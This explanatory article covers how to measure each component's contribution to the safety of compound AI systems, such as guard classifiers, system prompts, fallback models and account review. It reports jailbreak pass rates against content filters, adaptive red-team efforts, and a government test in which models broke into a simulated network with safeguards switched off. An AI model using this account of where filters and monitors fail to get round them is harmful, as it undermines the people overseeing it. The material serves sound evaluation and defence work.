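# Attributing safety properties to components within compound AI systems

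## Compound AI systems and the question of which part makes them safe

A compound AI system is a product in which one or more AI models work together with other parts, such as filters, document search and ordinary program code. Most chat assistants and coding agents have this form. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) contrasted such systems with the bare model, which only makes statistical predictions of, say, the next piece of text. Their colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on language models fetched documents for the model to read, and that 30% chained several steps together. Zaharia and colleagues gave control as one reason to build compound systems, since training influences a model but can hardly guarantee that it will avoid a given behaviour, whereas a developer can always filter its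 outputs. They also noted that a chatbot with a content filter can have security weaknesses that the model alone lacks.

The parts of a compound AI system together keep it safe, but it is often unclear how much each one contributes. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. So in those two fields, safeguards outside the model make Fable fit for public release. On other subjects, the model's own training is responsible for much of the refusing, and finding out how much each part contributes requires measurement.

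A *component* is any part that someone can remove, replace or switch off separately, including a stage of training. A *safeguard* is a component meant to prevent harmful outputs or actions. The *harness* is the orchestration code around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and decides the order of steps. A *configuration* is the exact set of components present in one test, with their versions, settings and order.

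### One harmful request, stage by stage

Suppose that a user asks a general-purpose assistant to break into a company's server, and that the assistant can search documents and run commands.

A model's refusals may already depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter setting in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

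The harness then combines the user's words with the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions. The system prompt can make the model more likely to decline a request, but it cannot block the request itself.

The next component, the input classifier, is a *guard classifier*, a separate model that reads requests or responses and flags harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-step version. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to cybersecurity. The probe's verdict and that of a language model trained as a classifier then determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable's place. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's performance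 on cybersecurity tasks is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 as a result. The probe also makes it harder to separate the model from the system around it, because it works on one model's activations. A developer who changes the model therefore cannot assume that the old probe still works.

If the request gets through, *retrieval* may fetch documents, such as a software manual or notes on the company's network, and place them in the model's input. Access controls can stop the harm by limiting the search to files the user is allowed to open. A developer can also check the fetched text. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that lets developers place checks at the input, dialogue, retrieval, execution and output stages.

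The model then answers or refuses. Refusal rates vary widely between models. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

A model that does not refuse may propose a tool call, such as a command to run on the server, and the harness controls whether it runs. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* separates checks on content, which sit between the model and the user, from checks on actions, which sit between the model's proposal and the machine that would execute it. A filter for harmful text may not flag a short command that deletes a database. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions and halts activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues, while in the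 API the task ends.

An output classifier reads the response before the user does and can withhold it. It cannot undo a command that has already run.

The last stage comes hours or weeks later, when the provider reviews the account. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated systems working with human reviewers, who can suspend an account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. This review comes too late to stop the original request but can prevent another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that the later check is also easier because a reviewer can consider an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of queries, while a model or filter has to judge each query as it arrives.

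### The stages inside the model

The model itself also has parts, which training adds in stages. In *pretraining* it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *Instruction tuning* then teaches it to do what users ask, and *safety training* teaches it which requests to decline. Each stage offers a different way to stop the request about the server. Filtering the pretraining data may leave the model without the knowledge to comply, whereas safety training leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists data filtering and post-training (everything after pretraining) as two separate interventions on the model, alongside monitoring and access control at deployment. Its fifth practice, evaluation before release, informs the choice of the other four but does not itself act on requests.

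Instruction tuning and safety training are less distinct than their names suggest, because developers often train for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Testers also cannot switch off a training stage in a finished model as they can a classifier. To see what safety training adds, they need a version of the model that never had it. Developers keep such versions. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" one and gives outside testers models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both.

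Anthropic confusingly describes two very different configurations as "without safeguards" in the same document. It applies the description to the helpful-only version and, a few lines later, to Mythos 5.1, which has had safety training. With no system prompt and no production classifiers, Mythos 5.1 still gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests.

### What a safety claim has to state

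Attribution is possible when a *safety property* is defined as a measured rate, *r*(*C*, *X*, *A*), for a stated configuration *C*, set of inputs *X* and kind of attacker *A*. The usual rate is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful attempts that produce a harmful result. The claim "This model is safe" does not specify a rate, a configuration, a set of inputs or a kind of attacker.

The configuration matters even when the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a safeguard update two months after the model's June 2026 launch reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Tests of "Fable 5" from before and after that update therefore measure different systems. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that Opus 4.8 answered a flagged request in Anthropic's coding tool, while the API refused it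 outright. Outside evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the product with its refusals and fallbacks included; both approaches are reasonable, but they give different results.

The inputs behind the 94.67% above were single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic also ran long conversations in which a simulated user pushed step by step towards something harmful. In these, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor overall but worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, differences that a single figure for "harmful requests" would hide.

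The attacker makes at least as much difference. An *adaptive attacker* adjusts each attempt to the safeguards present, which a fixed list of harmful questions cannot do. Developers now build automated adaptive attackers. Anthropic's is a helpful-only model that can make up to 400 calls to the system under test. It learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can go back and try something else. Human testers from the firm Trajectory Labs worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, they did get one with the help of a second, less capable model. Whether those four sessions count against Fable 5.1 depends on whether the safety claim treats the attacker's other tools as part of the system, so whoever makes the claim has to specify this in advance.

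A low attack success rate is easy to achieve on its own, since a system that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore also report the rate of *false refusals*, which are harmless requests that the system blocks or declines. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents the two rates together and reports an improvement in both. A safeguard's drawbacks often show up only in the false refusal rate. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. When a request falls back to a weaker model, testers have to decide whether to count the result as an answer or a refusal.

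Narayanan and Kapoor go further than asking for fuller labels. In their view, most safety questions can't be answered at the level of the model, because the model lacks the facts that would settle them. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malice is in the web page it links to, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but objects to the blanket statement, arguing that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The reply seems right about where to put safeguards, since the refusal rates above show that training alone can change a good deal. But even a bare model on an API is one configuration among others, and its refusal rate is a property of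 that configuration. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering has always assessed systems in a specific context. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, weather and speed limits, while work on frontier AI typically looks at models apart from any specific use.

### Three questions called attribution

People who ask which part makes a system safe may want to know any of three things:

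- *Contribution*: how much does a component change the rate?
- *Cause*: which component brought about this particular failure?
- *Transfer*: does a property survive when the component moves to another system?

Anthropic's figures for two of its models show how much the answers can differ. The company sent the same kinds of harmful request to each model twice, once through the API without a system prompt and once on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a system prompt. For Fable 5.1, it left the production classifiers out of both runs.

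| Model | Harmless responses, API without a system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Take the system prompt as the component. Its contribution to Fable 5.1 is large: harmful responses fall from 5.33% to 0.47%, a cut of about nine tenths. (It has a cost, as false refusals rise from none to 0.34%.)

In one of the API tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described in detail how to make an injection safer, which the graders marked as harmful. The test had no system prompt, so the failure came from the inclinations the model acquired in training, although someone could argue that a prompt would have prevented it and that omitting one was the real mistake. A bad answer on claude.ai is even harder to attribute, because the training and the prompt each had a chance to prevent it, and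 the average rates do not show which of them should have.

Moving to claude.ai cuts harmful responses by only about 60% on Opus 5, so the benefit measured on Fable 5.1 does not fully carry over, though the two models may also have had different prompts. The ranking of the models also reverses, so a company that chose Fable 5.1 over Opus 5 for its record on claude.ai, and then built its own product on the API without a system prompt, would have picked the worse model on this measure.

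Which answer someone needs depends on their situation. A developer about to replace the model inside a product mostly needs to know about transfer, because the prompts and classifiers stay while the model changes. Such changes happen often; for example, Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks. The same developer needs to know about contribution when deciding whether a classifier is worth its false refusals, and a later section gives the arithmetic.

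A buyer also needs the seller's test results to hold for the buyer's own configuration. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia and Zhu (2024) distinguish the producer of a model from the provider who sells a product based on it and the deployer who makes that product available to users. They observe that producers' internal evaluations tend to leave out providers and deployers. In their example, a test showing that a car's object recognition works well for parking is little evidence that the car can also manoeuvre and avoid obstacles.

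A certifier has to know which components a safety claim depends on, because those components must not change while the certificate is valid. The certifier therefore needs evidence of what each component contributes to safety and whether that transfers across the configurations the certificate allows, as well as tests of the components together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the remaining risk based on how well controls work individually and in combination.

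A court has to determine what caused a particular injury. An attack success rate of 0.47% does not show why one request got through, or whether the fault lay with the company that trained the model or the one that left out the system prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the idea of a safe model persists partly because it would make liability easy to assign, since the developer would be liable if the model's guarantee failed and not otherwise. When a product combines components from several companies, the court needs evidence of what each component did with the request.

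## Fixing the claim, the configuration and the measure

A tester learns something from removing a component only if nothing else changes at the same time. Before removing anything, the tester therefore writes down the claim, lists the components and decides what will count as a success, because anyone who makes those decisions after seeing the results can find almost any effect they hoped for.

### Writing the claim

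Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its capabilities. That includes harm nobody intended, such as a wrong answer to an innocent question about a drug dose. Anthropic also admits that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Besides the configuration and the inputs, a claim about a product needs four entries:

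- **The harm.** Two people reading the same transcript should agree on whether it happened. "Unsafe medical advice" is too vague, while "recommends more than the maximum dose on the label" will do.
- **The attacker.** This covers skill, access and the number of tries. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, so the claim has to state whether its rate is per attempt or per attacker.
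- **The baseline.** A tester might compare the product with a version that lacks one safeguard, with last month's release or with a model that never had safety training. The same safeguard can look valuable against one of these and useless against another.
- **The tolerated false refusals.** The claim gives the highest rate that the developer will accept, fixed before the test.

### Listing the components, including the hidden ones

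A company that builds on someone else's model can list its own prompts, classifiers and tools from its code, but the provider's parts are harder to identify. Anthropic, for example, describes its safeguards work as covering usage policy, model training, testing, real-time enforcement and the detection of new kinds of misuse, and a customer sees few of these in action.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. After each response, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. On Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78%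 is a share of what that classifier flagged, not of all harmful conversations. Because the assessment comes after the reply, a test that scores single replies would show no benefit from it, even if it leads Anthropic to stop a large misuse campaign a week later.

The tester's account can also be a hidden component, because GPT-6 Astra refuses more strictly for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context on these users. A tester who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account could plausibly be flagged halfway through, and the configuration tested second would then look safer because the system had become stricter. Randomizing the order and using a separate account for each configuration reduce this problem, but only the provider can confirm an account's status.

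For every component, the inventory should record its version, its settings, who controls it, whether the tester can switch it off and what trace it leaves when it acts. Where the tester does not know, the inventory should say "unknown", because leaving the row out would imply that the component does not exist.

### Telling a service-level block from the model's own refusal

When a request fails, either the model declined it or a filter at the provider's interface stopped it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts each. The models complied, fully or partly, 21% of the time and answered without complying 77% of the time. The remaining 2% of requests returned an API error showing that a safety filter had blocked them, and the paper rightly counts these separately from refusals.

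An error code is the clearest sign of a service-level block, and the wording of a reply is much weaker evidence. A short stock refusal may come from the model itself rather than a filter. In this study, 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, which Li and colleagues suspect reflects cruder safety training in older models. Testers can also overlook a classifier's role, because when Anthropic's classifiers pass a flagged request to a weaker model, a refusal from that model looks like any other unless the tester checks which model answered.

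A tester can run a model with published weights, but not a closed model, on their own machine without the provider's filters. If the local copy complies with a request and the hosted one consistently doesn't, with the same prompt and settings, something in the hosting is probably responsible.

We also can't tell what a model would have done with a request that was blocked. In Li and colleagues' data, the 16 models' own refusal rate would have averaged 77% if they had complied with every blocked request and 79% if they had refused them all. The range for a single model could be much wider. If all of the roughly 64 blocked requests came from one model, they would make up nearly a third of its 200 responses.

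An outsider needs the provider's help to close that gap, and to learn whether a filter's threshold changed during the test or whether a later review would have caught the misuse. Some providers have begun to help. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, partly because the company cannot make all safety-relevant information public. An evaluator with that access can at least ask which filters were running. Most customers will have to settle for a written answer from the provider, or for a range.

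### Testing the pipeline instead of the model

Most jailbreak research has tested attacks on a model alone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested what happens when a filter checks both the prompt and the response. They used 417 harmful requests, 417 harmless ones on matching topics, ten published attacks, six filters and seven models. Five of the models were small open-weight ones from the Llama, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen families, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The models are all old by now, but the lesson about measurement still applies.

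Xin and colleagues count an attack on the pipeline as successful only if the filter misses both the prompt and the response and a judge finds the response harmful. Their main results, however, give a *pass rate*, the share of all attempts that the filter misses, including attempts that the model refused. The pass rate can therefore exceed the attack success rate. One attack succeeded against GPT-4o alone only 5% of the time, yet 26% of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter. The second figure is higher because it includes harmless responses, which made up most of what got through.

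The two published figures put bounds on an attack's success rate against the model and filter combined. If the attack succeeds against the model alone at rate *s* and passes the filter at rate *p*, the combined rate lies between *s* + *p* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *s* and *p*. The table applies these bounds to CodeChameleon, an attack that succeeded against GPT-4o alone 71% of the time.

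| Filter | Attempts that pass the filter | Possible success rate against the pipeline | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 41% | 12–41% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 13% | 0–13% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 100% | 71% | 12% |
| o3, used as a filter | 2% | 0–2% | 14% |

A model-only result of 71% is compatible with a product risk anywhere from zero to 71%. PromptGuard's perfect score is worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. InjecGuard let through 63% of another attack's attempts on GPT-4o and caught only 47% of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, although it looks like the best choice here.

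A model-only test can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Against Mistral-7B alone, an attack called Adaptive succeeded 99% of the time and one called CodeChameleon 42%. With OpenAI's moderation filter in place, practically none of the Adaptive attempts passed, but CodeChameleon must still have succeeded at least 6% of the time. A developer who prioritized attacks by the model-only results would have started with the one that the filter already stopped.

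Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, and that earlier work may have overestimated the practical threat. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one of the six filters flags everything. The second is fair for these attacks, but most of them were not designed to get past a filter, as an adaptive attacker's would be.

### A result that belongs to its configuration

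A configuration also includes the test environment, as a recent result from the UK government's AI Security Institute shows. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports success in 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

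The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and states that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, but they had no login credentials or internet connection. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI later launched the model with tighter safeguards.

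In Anthropic's terms, this is a measurement of capability. It is a good baseline for OpenAI's safeguards because it shows what they have to hold back, but measuring how much they do hold back would also require running the same network with the safeguards on. Thesis9 takes "safeguards off" to cover safety training as well as filters, and a test that removes both together cannot separate their effects.

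Because a setup error gave the models extra access, it is also impossible to tell from these runs how often the models would have broken in from outside. In the next version, the institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which would isolate the effect of the extra access.

The budget is also part of the configuration. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting. In separate work, the AI Security Institute found that raising the usual caps on computing effort changes the measured capability of AI agents. A tester who gives one configuration a larger budget than another will mistake the effect of the budget for the effect of a component.

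### How the grader can create an effect

Most testers can't afford to have experts read thousands of responses, so they use automated graders. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these graders with human labels on two datasets. Five of the graders rely on a general-purpose language model, and the study used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods.

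On the harder dataset, people judged 73 of 330 responses to be real successes. The JADES grader did best, with 95.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The JailbreakBench grader reached 85.5% accuracy, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successes were real ones. Mu's figures imply that it marked about 75% of the real successes and about 12% of the failures as successes.

Errors like these distort a component's effect in a predictable way. Let *r* be the true attack success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* its false-positive rate. The measured rate is then

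*m* = *t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

If no attack succeeds in either of two configurations, but a tester grades the first run with JailbreakBench and the second with JADES, the measured attack success rate falls from about 12% to 4%. The tester would then attribute the drop to whatever component they added between the runs, even though the change of grader caused it.

Using one grader throughout does not fully solve the problem, because a component can change how often the grader errs. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals also supplied a safe alternative, such as general information on the topic. A poor grader may mistake these replies for compliance. Suppose a new system prompt makes the model offer alternatives instead of refusing flatly, and the true success rate stays at 5%. If the grader misses some real successes and never misreads a flat refusal, but wrongly counts 12% of the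 new replies as successes, the measured rate rises from about 4% to 15%. The prompt then appears to have nearly quadrupled a risk that it did not change.

When the error rates do stay constant, the grader makes real effects look smaller. The measured change equals the true change multiplied by *t* − *f*, which is about 0.64 for JailbreakBench here, so a true fall of 20 points shows up as 13. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for this with *r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). The safest way to learn them is to have people label a random sample from each configuration without knowing which configuration it came from. Mu's values shouldn't simply be copied, since the datasets are small and entirely in English, and each came from a team that had also built one of the graders. (JADES did come first on both, including the one its own developers did not make.)

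Graders can also refuse to classify responses, as the judge model in Li and colleagues' study did for 0.5% of them. If those are the most harmful responses, dropping them makes the system look safer than it is, and the distortion would be serious if the true rate of harmful responses were 1%. Mu chose a judge without safety restrictions to reduce such refusals. Using the same model as both guard classifier and grader is also unwise, because the grader will probably miss the harmful responses that the guard misses.

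### Sample size and repeated runs

Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Safety claims demand more trials. If a tester sees no successful attacks in *n* independent attempts, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so 100 attempts without a successful attack support a claim of "below 3%" and 300 support "below 1%".

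Comparing two configurations takes more attempts. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 430 attempts in each configuration. For a fall from 5% to 3%, the tester needs about 1,500 in each. Many safeguards added to an already cautious system have effects of that smaller size.

A tester learns less from repeating a request than from adding a new one. If a model nearly always refuses a particular request, asking five times reveals little more than asking once. With *k* runs per request and a correlation of *c* between their results, the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*. For 300 requests with five runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,500 runs are equivalent to about 357 independent runs.

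Some repeats are still necessary, because they show how much the results move when nothing has changed. Li and colleagues ran 138 of their prompts a second time on 13 models. The overall pattern barely changed, but the rates of individual refusal features, such as apologies, differed by an average of three percentage points. A tester who finds a two-point effect in a study of that size should treat it with caution. Adaptive attackers add further noise. The format of a question can also shift the result, so the tester should keep it fixed.

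Testers can save money by using the results so far to decide when to stop. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The stopping rule has to depend on precision, because a tester who stops as soon as a safeguard looks good will overestimate it. Testers also need a rule for counting runs that break. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt on the simulated network, and "11 out of 11" and "11 out of 12" are both defensible if the tester chose between them beforehand.

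### A specification for a customer-service assistant

Suppose that an invented online shop runs an assistant on another company's hosted model. The assistant answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds. The shop wants to know whether its output classifier, which looks for personal data in replies, is worth keeping. Its specification could look like this:

| Entry | What the shop writes down |
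|---|---|
| Claim | With all safeguards on, fewer than 1% of attack conversations disclose another customer's data, and the assistant turns away fewer than 2% of ordinary requests, each at 95% confidence. |
| Harm | A reply contains the address, phone number or order contents of anyone except the signed-in customer. Wrongful refunds need a separate claim. |
| Attacker | An outsider with one ordinary account who knows the target's name, adapts to each reply and may send 20 messages in one conversation per target. |
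| Component under test | Output classifier, version 2.3, threshold 0.7. |
| Baseline | The same product with that classifier off. |
| Components held fixed | Dated model version, system prompt 14, input classifier, retrieval over orders and staff notes, refund tool, harness release 3.2. |
| Components outside the shop's control | The provider's request filter, account risk rating and later review. The provider confirms their status in writing, or the shop enters "unknown". |
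| Inputs | 800 attack scenarios, each aimed at a different made-up customer whose record the shop has planted, and 1,500 harmless requests based on real chats. |
| Procedure | The shop runs both configurations over the same days, in random order, from separate accounts. The attacker starts afresh in each, since replaying old attacks would not be adaptive. |
| Outcome codes | Disclosure, answer without disclosure, model refusal, input block, output block, provider error, fallback to another model, time-out. |
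| Grading | A program searches every reply for the planted details. Two people who do not know the configuration check all its hits and 200 other replies from each configuration, and classify every apparent refusal of a harmless request. |
| Broken runs | The shop repeats them once. Any that break again count against the product. |
| Pass mark | With all safeguards on, at most 3 disclosures in 800 conversations and at most 20 false refusals in 1,500 requests. |
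| Smallest effect the test can find | A fall in disclosures from 3% to 1%, in about four tests out of five. |
| Repeats | 100 of the scenarios, five extra times in each configuration. The shop reports these separately and does not add them to the 800. |
| Expiry | The result lapses when any listed version or setting changes, or when the provider announces a change to its filters. |

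## How to calculate each component's contribution

The shop's specification compares two configurations, one with the output classifier on and one with it off. Most products have several safeguards, so a tester can compare many pairs of configurations, and the same component's measured contribution can differ greatly from pair to pair.

Suppose an assistant has three safeguards: safety training (T), an input classifier (I) and an output classifier (O). A tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to the assistant under every combination of these safeguards. Let *v*(*S*) be the number of requests the assistant stops when only the safeguards in *S* are on. The attack success rate is then 1 − *v*(*S*)/100.

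| Safeguards on | Requests stopped | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| T | 80 | 20 |
| I | 70 | 30 |
| O | 60 | 40 |
| T and I | 90 | 10 |
| T and O | 85 | 15 |
| I and O | 88 | 12 |
| T, I and O | 93 | 7 |

### Adding one safeguard, or removing one

The *add-one-in effect* is the change when one component joins a system with no other safeguard. For component *i* it is

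*v*({*i*}) − *v*(none),

which gives 80 for T, 70 for I and 60 for O. It tells a developer how much protection a component would provide if everything else failed.

The *leave-one-out effect* is the change when one component leaves the full system. With *N* for the full set of safeguards, it is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*),

which gives 5 for T, 8 for I and 3 for O. It tells the developer what the product would lose if that component went down tomorrow.

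T comes first on one measure and second on the other. The reason becomes clear if we count which safeguards would stop each request. As long as a safeguard's verdict on a request does not depend on which others are on, the eight totals above determine these counts:

| Safeguards that would stop the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| T only | 5 |
| I only | 8 |
| O only | 3 |
| T and I, but not O | 20 |
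| T and O, but not I | 15 |
| I and O, but not T | 2 |
| All three | 40 |
| None | 7 |

A component's leave-one-out effect counts only the requests that no other component would stop. T stops the most requests, 80, but at least one classifier would also stop 75 of them. The input classifier stops fewer, but 8 of those would get past every other component.

That is also why redundancy makes every component look dispensable. For 77 of the 93 stopped requests, at least two safeguards would each have stopped the request, so removing any one safeguard lets none of those 77 through. The three leave-one-out effects add up to only 16. Someone who treated these effects as each component's value might remove both T and I, expecting 13 more requests to get through, when 33 would.

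Even a small leave-one-out effect can be large relative to the number of attacks that succeed against the full system. Without the input classifier, the number of successful attacks more than doubles, from 7 to 15.

A component's performance alone can be almost unrelated to its leave-one-out effect. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, compared how well language models performed alone with how much a group's performance fell when one model was removed. They found no significant relationship in 12 of 15 settings, and only weak ones in the other three. The settings mostly tested reasoning, coding and knowledge, but the results are a good reason not to guess a component's leave-one-out effect from its score in isolation.

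### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides what a group achieves among its members. To calculate it, switch the safeguards on one at a time, count how many more requests each one stops as it joins, and average over every possible order. For *k* components, the formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

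Three safeguards have six possible orders. T comes first in two of them and adds 80 each time. It comes second in two, adding 20 after I and 25 after O. It comes last in the other two and adds 5 each time. The average is (80 + 80 + 20 + 25 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 35.8. The same calculation gives 32.3 for I and 24.8 for O, and the three values add up to 93.

A shortcut in this example is to split each stopped request equally among the safeguards that would stop it. T gets all of 5 requests, half of 20, half of 15 and a third of 40, which again totals 35.8. This works because, in any order, the credit for a request goes to the first safeguard added that would stop it, and each safeguard that would stop it is equally likely to be added first. The shortcut fails if one safeguard's output depends on another's, but the formula still applies.

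Feng and colleagues explain that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes any outcome gets nothing, and a member's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. The last property lets a tester work request by request.

Splitting credit equally is a choice, and live products usually log only the component that acted first, which gives it all the credit. If requests pass through the input classifier, then the model, then the output classifier, the logs will show 70 blocks, 20 refusals and 3 blocks respectively. These figures also add up to 93, but they reflect only one of the six possible orders, and they make the output classifier look nearly useless because it comes last.

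### Full factorial designs and interaction

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of components, as the tester did here. It provides all the measures above from one set of data, and it also shows *interactions*, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. For T and I with O off, the interaction is

*v*(T and I) − *v*(T) − *v*(I) + *v*(none) = 90 − 80 − 70 + 0 = −60.

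The result is negative because adding 80 and 70 counts 60 requests twice. The interaction between I and O is −42 when T is off but −2 when T is on, so a tester who reports an interaction needs to say which other components were running.

Any two good safeguards will have a negative interaction on this scale, because together they cannot stop more than 100 requests out of 100. Comparing the results with what independence would predict is more informative. If safeguards fail independently, the share of requests that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that get past each one. For I and O, that is 30% × 40% = 12%, exactly what the tester observed, despite the interaction of −42. For T and O, independence predicts that 8 requests get through, but 15 did. For all three, it predicts 20% × 30% × 40%, or 2.4 requests, but 7 got through. In these last two cases the failures are correlated,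 meaning the safeguards miss the same requests more often than chance would predict.

Besides overlapping, safeguards in real systems may interact in ways that make attacks more successful. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents acting as operators in simulated control rooms. With GPT-5.4 mini as the operator, a full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 and 11.1 percentage points in two settings. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same guardrails raised it by 9.8 points in one of those settings. The suggested explanation is that Haiku wrote more of its harmful turns as ordinary prose, which the guardrails' classifier did not recognise as actions. That would explain why the guardrails failed to help, but not why attack success rose, so either there was another cause or part of the increase was noise. If the increase is real, the equal-splitting shortcut would not work for this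 system, because it assumes that adding a safeguard never lets through a request that would otherwise have been stopped.

### Replacing a component instead of removing it

A tester can also leave a component's place in the system intact and change what fills it. An *inert substitute* does nothing useful but keeps the rest of the machinery running. For a classifier, it could be a version that the harness still calls but that always answers "harmless". For a system prompt, it could be neutral text of the same length. The component's effect is then

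*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* with *i* inert).

A *perfect substitute* always gives the right answer, which a tester can arrange by having it look up the correct label for each test request. The possible gain from improving the component is

*v*(*N* with *i* perfect) − *v*(*N*).

In the example, a perfect version of any one safeguard would stop the remaining 7 requests. The gains differ when a safeguard covers only part of the traffic. If 4 of the 7 requests succeed through a tool call that the output classifier doesn't cover, a perfect version of that classifier would stop only the other 3. A perfect version also has to let harmless requests through.

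*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) found large differences between the effects of removing a component and replacing it. The researchers studied their own group's gateway, which screens an agent's tool calls for prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads). The gateway refers uncertain inputs to a neural classifier, the arbitrator, which received 7,453 of the 25,000 test prompts. Switching the arbitrator off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway handled the prompts the arbitrator would have judged. When the researchers kept the arbitrator in place and fixed its verdict, at most 152 decisions could change.

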